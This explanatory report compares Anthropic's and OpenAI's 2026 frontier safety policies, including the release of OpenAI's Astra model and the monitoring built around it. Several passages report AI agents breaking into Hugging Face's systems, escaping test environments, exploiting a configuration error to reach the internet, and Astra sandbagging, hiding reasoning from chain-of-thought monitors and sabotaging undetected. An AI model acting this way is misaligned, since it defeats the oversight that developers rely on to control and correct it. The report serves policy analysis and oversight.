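For each threshold, the new policy lists separately what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. The old policy had combined the two. Anthropic calls the industry list its "north star" but says it can't commit to following it alone.

| Matter | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
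|---|---|---|
| General rule | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Publish the risks and explain whether the benefits justify them |
| Safeguards not ready | Equally strong interim measures; failing those, withdraw the model or delete its weights | No general rule; a promise to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Help to novices with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever competitors do |
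| Help to expert teams with such weapons | ASL-4 expected, details to follow | Protections as strong as ASL-3 over more kinds of use; security near RAND's SL4 recommended to the industry |
| Dramatic acceleration of AI research | Security against states at a minimum | Security research, internal monitoring and audits; security near SL4 recommended to the industry |
| Competitors without safeguards | May lower its own, while acknowledging the risk and lobbying the US government | May argue that it adds little risk, if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |
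| Changes to the policy | Published before they take effect | Published on or before the day they take effect |

The main retreat is in the rows on expert teams and AI research. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to need protection against state-backed hackers, at about the level of SL4, and would have had to pause without it. Now it recommends that protection to everybody but promises less itself. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors were lax, and now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

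The industry recommendations are also less specific than the old safety levels. Anthropic asks a developer for "a strong argument" that its model will not make a given catastrophe significantly more likely, but does not specify which safeguards to use. It had found lists of controls for future models too rigid. It concedes that developers may disagree about which arguments are good enough, and says it would be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments succeed.

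Anthropic also made smaller changes. It removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks, along with cyberattacks, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. Williams and Freund could find no explanation for these removals. The company also dropped its promise to notify the US government when a model needs more than ASL-2. It added a category for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and staff can now report a breach of the policy to more than one person, including an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

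Anthropic has amended the policy four times since, most recently in version 3.4, without changing this structure. In May 2026 it redefined the threshold for expert weapons teams. A model now reaches the threshold if it can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists such a team would otherwise have to recruit. The required harm used to be far greater than that of Covid-19 and is now comparable to it or worse. It is hard to tell whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach, since the required ability went up and the required harm came down. In October, the company's public list of safety goals still used the February definition.

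### The argument from competition

Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, the most important of which was competition. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence what happens. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

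Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals each run a 2 percent risk of catastrophe per year and a careful company runs a 1 percent risk, all independent. The total risk is about 4.9 percent. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 4 percent. The pause would do harm only if it raised each rival's risk above about 2.5 percent. That could happen if the careful company's research and example had been restraining its rivals, or if they took over its customers and staff and grew faster. Anthropic may be right that it has such an influence, but the existence of careless rivals isn't enough to establish it.

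A pause could also make rivals and governments more careful. Williams and Freund think it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted the collective action that the company says is missing. They doubt that people would react the same way to a published report that found the risk unacceptable but justified releasing the model anyway.

Karnofsky expects the opposite. He thought that in the politics of early 2026, a company that paused alone would look deluded and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company is more persuasive when it asks for a general slowdown while it is winning. He doesn't rule out that a lone pause could one day be the best option, but he objects to promising one in advance, because whether it would work depends on the evidence and the political mood at the time, and he doesn't think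 anyone can write those conditions down reliably.

### Requirements that nobody expected to meet

Another reason for the change was the pressure the old rules put on people inside the company. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would pass the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build defences against states in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same. Everyone involved therefore knew that finding a model had passed a threshold would do the company great damage. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds, or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

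Anthropic could have avoided the problem by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet, but it said this would have betrayed the spirit of the policy. Williams and Freund accept that the old rules gave the company a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold.

Anthropic's evidence that the requirements were out of reach is weaker than it looks. Its announcement cites RAND's judgement that SL5 is not currently possible, but SL5 is a harder standard than the one Anthropic withdrew. Anthropic's own recommendation for the higher thresholds is security near SL4, which RAND did not describe as impossible. SL5 was still relevant, because Anthropic said in version 2.2 that the AI research threshold might need more than ASL-4.

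Removing the penalty also weakens the motive to prepare. Karnofsky grants that the risk of having to stop training is a stronger incentive than embarrassment and a bad performance review. He is still fairly optimistic, because he thinks the old policy got results mainly by making a goal public and giving it the leadership's support, and because people work harder towards a target they can reach. The ASL-3 filters fit this view, since Anthropic built them to meet a demanding standard that turned out to be achievable. But the filters were also a condition of releasing the model, so this example doesn't establish that a public goal alone would have been enough.

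### The gap between safe and dangerous

The old plan assumed that it would be clear when a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic would strengthen its own safeguards and then use its test results to convince governments and other companies to do the same. In practice, Anthropic could not show that the biological risk was either low or high, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". This uncertainty weakened its case to others at a time when governments were more interested in competitiveness and growth.

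Unclear evidence explains well why the thresholds failed to persuade other people, but it is a poor reason for Anthropic to relax its own rules, because the rule that put Opus 4 under ASL-3 already covered that situation. The lack of clear evidence supports the rewrite only when combined with the argument from competition, since a company that pauses without proof of danger is unlikely to persuade others to do the same. Anthropic seems to agree that developers should bear the burden of proof, because it kept that principle in its recommendations to the industry.

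Karnofsky acknowledges that regulators could interpret the new policy in two ways. They might dismiss its recommendations as empty talk, since Anthropic won't follow them on its own, or they might conclude that even a company worried about these risks cannot control them without the law. He considers both mostly true and sees little value in hiding either. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should therefore do more to get stronger regulation, because by its own reasoning nothing else solves the problem. They recognise that the company has taken some steps and that the political climate makes stronger regulation difficult to get.

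Other companies may also treat the rewrite as permission to weaken their own promises. Eleven had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026, many modelled on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will do so without publishing anything in return. OpenAI had already adopted a clause in 2025 that made its standards depend on rivals, as Anthropic's now do. Karnofsky thinks little would be lost, because he doesn't believe any leading developer would pause for long on the strength of such a policy. If he is right, the old promises, including Anthropic's, were worth less than they appeared.

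### Promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic kept some commitments to delay its models. These apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will delay development and release until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, delaying as long as necessary to do so. If a competitor introduces a single safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and no more expensive to adopt, the company will make a significant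 effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything. Williams and Freund welcome this last promise and would like other companies to copy it.

The commitments to delay don't cover the situation Anthropic is most worried about, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Neither promise applies then, because Anthropic has no clear lead and can't say that all its competitors are careful. Both promises also require good evidence about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards, which Anthropic says it will often lack. In cases of doubt it will use its best judgement. Karnofsky regards the appendix mostly as a statement of intentions and expects little benefit or harm from it. It might matter more if the leading companies began showing one another how they contain risks, since Anthropic would then have more of the evidence it needs to apply its promise to match careful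 competitors.

In April 2026, after readers asked about the wording, Anthropic added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. Under the current text, the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. The addition makes clear that, in rewriting the policy, Anthropic had not decided to go ahead whatever the risk, but outsiders could never show that it had failed to strongly consider a pause.

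### Risk Reports

Anthropic now promises to say how large it thinks the risk is, rather than to keep the risk acceptable. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and released the first with version 3.0. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report covers all the company's public models at once. It also covers models used only inside the company if they do large-scale research with full autonomy or could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

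For each kind of catastrophe, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards and says whether its models have crossed the relevant threshold and whether it is meeting its own recommendations to the industry. It then judges the overall risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. The company promises to admit when it believes a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total risk given the rival models that exist. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in a report, it must maintain that safeguard or disclose the change.

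The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what to do about it. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the industry as a whole is high but wants to go ahead largely because its own share is small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic must then explain how its safeguards compare with those of competitors, what good comes of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. This is more demanding than the old escape clause, which didn't require a published comparison or the trust's approval.

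Anthropic still makes these judgements itself. The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides what counts as one. In his reading, it could keep every commitment in the document and still face almost no meaningful limits on which models it releases. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances, though the trust has been able to request it since April 2026.

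Employees are another check, because they can compare the public report with what they know. Anthropic weakened that check somewhat in version 3.4. Under version 3.0, all staff with ordinary clearance would see the complete report. Now the company only has to show it to at least 200 people, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because it was growing and some of the information was extremely sensitive. In the same update, it promised to disclose every redaction in the public version. It also no longer says that separate internal reviewers will criticise each draft, only that it will seek comprehensive internal feedback.

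### The Roadmap and its grades

Anthropic now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates, to push its own staff. The goals are meant to be ambitious but achievable, and the company does not call them hard commitments. It can change them, but says it will try not to make a goal easier simply because it can't meet it. Anthropic (2026) logs the results by date, and Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of goals completed, changed or dropped. By 19 October 2026 the company had graded itself as follows.

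| Goal | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Begin one to three experimental security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Internal report on the retention of customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, recorded on 8 July |
| Plan for working under extreme security | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
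| Prototype that checks which weights produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Keep Claude's training in line with its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired, with some testing less extensive than intended |
| Automated search for jailbreaks that beats the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of AI development, checked by AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |
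| A long list of ordinary security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

Some of the early goals were modest. Anthropic had been highly confident that it could write a report on data retention and begin at least one security project. The report was supposed to lead to further goals, but in May the company decided not to set any, saying that a major internal project would do the work instead.

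The jailbreak goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in meeting it. It built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of its human bounty hunters. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the system did better in 23 and tied in one. It needed one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The result is substantial and came nearly three months ahead of schedule, but the original goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, and the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic also decided for itself that the test had been passed, and a fuller account is still to come.

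The security experiments produced working tools. Anthropic now signs all its models' internal traffic to check that outputs come from the right weights, which would help it notice if an attacker had secretly altered a model. The checks have caught one harmless fault so far. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

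The goal about Claude's published principles shows how flexible the system is. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against them. It did so, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped doing it routinely. It admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. In July it had also changed the deadline for publishing new versions of the principles, and called the change a clarification. The deadline used to be 90 days after an internal update and is now 90 days after the deployment of a model trained on that update, so a new version can stay private for longer.

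Anthropic disclosed all of these changes, and several make sense. When it postponed the extreme-security plan in May, it said it was moving people to ordinary security work that would do more good. The old policy made that kind of decision difficult. But a company that had fallen behind could give the same explanation, and an outsider who sees only the public log would have trouble telling the difference.

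In October, Anthropic also added goals related to the complaint about regulation. It will publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies. By 15 January 2027, it will either propose ways for governments to control the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to.

### GovAI researchers' second thoughts

Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks without the pause promise, since breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. They became more positive as they studied the new policy. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause had made the promise conditional, so they thought less had been lost than many critics believed.

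They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused when required, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering internal models, which can be dangerous before release. They note that no other leading company explained its decisions in this structured way. They think the Roadmap makes it easier to see whether Anthropic is getting closer to the standards it recommends.

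Anthropic could also have published the reports and the Roadmap while keeping the promise. Karnofsky thinks the Roadmap would have failed, because teams would have had one plan based on what was achievable and another based on whatever would make the risk very low. He sees less conflict between the promise and the Risk Reports, but thinks their writers would have faced constant pressure to find that no threshold had been crossed. His argument is stronger for the Roadmap than for the reports, since Anthropic had already published a frank safeguards report in 2025 under the old rules.

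Williams and Freund would also have liked more firm promises, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before the company releases a model above a certain level of ability. Either would be a relatively small burden and wouldn't depend on competitors. They left open whether the rewrite would do more good than harm, which they said would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

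## OpenAI's Astra and the Critical cybersecurity threshold, August and September 2026

When Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause in February 2026, OpenAI still had a similar written rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the highest capability threshold, called Critical, until it has specified safeguards and security controls fit for that level. OpenAI first had to consider this rule in August 2026, because its model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software. The company slowed its work for several weeks and released Astra on 3 September.

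### The second version of the framework

OpenAI tested Astra under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. This version dropped the grades "low" and "medium", which the company had not used in practice, and began to judge abilities and safeguards separately. Staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do, based on tests of a variant that rarely refuses questions. If the model crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report on how well its protections work. Previously, OpenAI had assessed safeguards by repeating the capability tests with them switched on, a method it now called flawed.

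The company uses five criteria to choose which risks to track. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions. AI must have a plausible way to cause it, and testers must be able to measure the abilities involved. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could do the same thing on the same scale, or as cheaply, with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must either be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy.

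Three areas met all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up AI research). OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of abilities that it studies without setting thresholds. That list also includes undermining safeguards and "sandbagging" (deliberately doing badly on a test), both of which became relevant to Astra.

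### High and Critical in cybersecurity

A model reaches High if it significantly increases a risk that already exists, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, much depends on "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal |
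| Before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| During development | Security controls, and safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and controls that would meet a Critical standard, then sufficient safeguards throughout |

A misaligned model, one that acts against its developers' intentions, could do damage before anyone outside the company had access to it. This is one reason the Critical rules apply during development.

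OpenAI first rated a model High for biology in 2025, and first treated one as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. It had published pages of example safeguards for High models, including filters, identity checks, monitoring and isolated computing environments, but no examples for Critical models. It wrote in 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

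### Who advises and who decides

The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI, reads the reports and recommends what to do. It can find that a model has crossed a threshold, ask for deeper testing, or judge the safeguards inadequate. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

The group's independence is limited. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can make decisions without it. OpenAI stated that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. Outside experts take part when OpenAI asks them to. OpenAI did not report the group's advice about Astra in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August, 1 September and 3 September 2026.

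*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, whose staff did this work, in July 2026. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained.

### If a competitor has weaker safeguards

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in one area if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

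OpenAI's escape clause requires the company's safeguards to be more protective than its rival's. Anthropic's clause of the same period had no such requirement, so OpenAI's is stricter in that respect. But OpenAI's safeguards might need to be only slightly more protective, and if the rival had none, almost any safeguard would meet the requirement.

Competitors' models can also influence a decision even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk those models already create when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The duty to announce an adjustment doesn't cover this weighing of risks, so outsiders might never learn how much it mattered. OpenAI did not cite the clause in any of its four announcements about Astra.

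### From the Hugging Face incident to Astra's release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume.

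OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries many ways of doing a task and is rewarded for the successful ones. OpenAI used the pause to strengthen its research systems, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* notes that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 escapes by AI agents from test environments.

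On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

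By 18 August, OpenAI had resumed some of this work, but a significant number of Astra jobs had yet to move to more secure systems, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company also described the new monitoring, in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small piece of text. The detectors pass suspicious cases to automated investigators with more computing power, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

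OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone stops the model. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computation as the activity it watches, though this proportion varies a lot between kinds of work.

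OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements for it. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical, a rating it had given no earlier model, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first, and planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On 3 September, it released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks after first saying that it could not rule out that the model was Critical.

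OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from using it to fix weaknesses in their systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI also warned that the new checks might interrupt harmless work with no obvious connection to security, particularly when an agent ran for a long time.

### How strong the evidence was

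OpenAI based the rating on automated tests and expert-led assessments. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during that test. In the expert-led assessments, it found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system, and combined them into complete attacks.

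These results don't cover everything in the definition. The first way to reach Critical requires zero-days of all severity levels in "many" critical systems, but OpenAI's published examples come mainly from browser software and one operating system. The company may have kept other evidence private because details of unfixed flaws would help attackers.

The security company Irregular also found large gains. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which tested attacks against real software and hardware, Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, Elite. Astra is therefore a borderline case on this test, and OpenAI was fairly cautious in judging it.

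The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gave stronger support for the rating. The institute, part of the British government, had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without planting a way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it without human help in every run they completed. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

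| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months on the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its simulated networks. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

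This evidence mostly concerns the second way to reach Critical, which is planning and carrying out a novel attack from a general goal. But all 23 successes were against the same network, so they reveal less about how the models would do on other networks than the perfect score suggests. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but provides no evidence on whether the public version is safe.

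### What the framework required

OpenAI had promised additional safeguards during development for any model that had reached Critical or was forecast to reach it, whether or not it planned to release the model. That promise seems to cover the situation on 7 August, when the company was still unsure. The measures it announced that day fit the requirement, and OpenAI took them before it had proof, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

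It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. Read strictly, the promise required OpenAI to stop developing Astra until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI didn't stop completely, because Astra work that met the new security requirements could continue. On a looser reading, those requirements were the standard, and each piece of work could resume once it met them. The wording allows this, but it means OpenAI was writing the standard in the same weeks that it was deciding whether it had met that standard.

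The large run, meant for future versions of Astra, raises the same issue. OpenAI restarted it four days before publicly confirming that Astra was Critical. Outsiders can't check whether the new requirements were demanding enough because the company described them only in general terms.

OpenAI also failed to update the framework before a model reached Critical, though it had expected to. It had not firmly promised to do so, and it may have been surprised by how quickly Astra improved. Still, the update was the obvious place to define a Critical standard. Without it, the company had to work out the details under pressure, with a commercially important model waiting.

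The 2025 examples for High models already included AI monitors, isolated environments, limits on internet access and vetting of users. Most of what OpenAI improvised was how strict to make such protections and where to apply them. Its additions included detectors that run on every token, the 30-minute rule, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it.

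### What followed from the incident instead

Some of the most expensive steps were responses to the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI would presumably have taken them even if Astra had been a weaker model. OpenAI described the incident and Astra together, but readers can tell from its August and September posts which of the two prompted many of the steps.

| Step | Cause |
|---|---|
| Stopping advanced models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Incident |
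| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Incident |
| Monitoring all reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Probably the incident, since it also covers models below Critical |
| Holding back the largest run until 28 August | Both, as far as the posts show |
| Monitoring every use of Astra with tools | Threshold |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Threshold |
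| Limiting access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities | Threshold |

OpenAI stated on 1 September that it had paused the training after the incident to strengthen its systems, so the two-week pause is weak evidence that a written threshold can make a company stop. The threshold did change how OpenAI handled Astra and seems to have delayed the release, but OpenAI did not say by how long. These events are compatible with Karnofsky's view that no leading developer would pause for long because of such a policy.

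The incident also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's thresholds. The damage came from AI that was not under the strictest rules, since OpenAI had rated no model Critical before Astra, and Astra was not involved. The framework required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of High models. But OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools.

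Most of the framework's procedures are also tied to product launches. OpenAI must run its standard tests before it deploys a model, and it tests earlier in development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk. But an agent can cause harm during a research test, long before anyone prepares to launch it. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, since it wrote in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

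### How much protection is enough

OpenAI's test for releasing Astra was whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2 of the framework, promised stronger requirements for what that phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that the phrase hardly means anything because it would fit any dangerous level of ability equally well. The critic thought many of the suggested protections against misuse were sensible but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice", and considered the security principles too general to show how secure the company would be.

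The critic was writing about the High standard, more than a year before Astra. The objection applies even more to Critical, because OpenAI had not published even a list of examples for it. OpenAI could have set a figure, such as the number of hours a skilled attacker must spend to get past the safeguards. Outsiders could then compare the results with that figure, and OpenAI would find it harder to adjust its idea of "sufficient" to suit a launch date, although any figure would be somewhat arbitrary and attackers improve.

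OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests in tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 59 percent. Whether the remaining 8.5 percent is acceptable for a model this capable depends on how well the other safeguards, such as filters and investigations of suspicious accounts, catch what gets through. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate it needed.

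The evidence on misalignment is more mixed. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face incident, in which the models could attack surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many warnings for more serious misbehaviour.

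However, on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the outside components that programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding and OpenAI's can both be true, since a model may behave well in the situations its developer trained and tested for and worse in others. OpenAI's test also resembled an incident the company already knew about.

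Astra is also harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade detection, it could sandbag (deliberately underperform) without getting caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage without alerting the monitors. OpenAI stressed that it had instructed the model to hide in most of these tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall.

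This weakens one of the main protections that OpenAI had just built at great expense. OpenAI had anticipated the problem in its 2025 framework, which listed a possible response for High and Critical models, namely requiring that the case for the safeguards hold up even if the model can undermine them. In the overview, OpenAI called alignment its main defence and monitoring an additional layer, and said it was still investigating. It did not explain there why it considered the remaining risk small enough, but it deserves credit for disclosing a result that counted against its own safeguards.

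### The promised rewrite

On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite already under way. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of the framework. In 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements, in which it still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

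OpenAI has published parts of what a new version might contain. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed that developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, detailed arguments from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treated this as a long-term aim and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

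EconoTimes reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time, the monitors detected the failure. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt, which is much better than waiting up to an hour for people to decide.

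OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI also said that it had delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it could not yet meet its own safety standards (Anthropic also delayed releases that autumn, over its threshold for AI research). These rules are a more direct response than version 2 to the gap that the July incident exposed. But as long as they are outside the framework, OpenAI can change them without the Safety Advisory Group review that an amendment to the framework requires.

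Outsiders may soon be able to judge some of this for themselves. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that METR and three other organisations would begin examining its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

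## Anthropic's AI research threshold and its release delay, autumn 2026

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that it had reached its capability threshold for AI that automates AI research. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was holding back new models while it improved their safeguards. OpenAI had slowed its work on Astra in August under a rule that required it to halt. Anthropic had dropped its own general rule of that kind in February, so its leaders had much more freedom in how they responded.

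### Two routes to the threshold

The danger behind this threshold is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems until progress is too fast for people to understand and control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies the threshold to any field where very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now the company assesses only AI research, because it expects models to be good at this work early and because faster AI research could very quickly bring about the other dangers the policy covers.

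The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which could happen while the company still needs its researchers.

To find a dramatic acceleration, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the normal rate. It compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

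### Why ninefold becomes 81-fold

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years of normal progress in one year. In its example, developers normally train with three times as much computing power each year, and better methods make each unit of computation three times as effective, so effective compute grows ninefold a year. Over two years it grows 81-fold (9 × 9), so a developer progressing at double the normal rate would need an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain. In general, if the normal yearly gain is *g*, progress at *r* times the normal rate gives a yearly gain of *g* to the power *r*.

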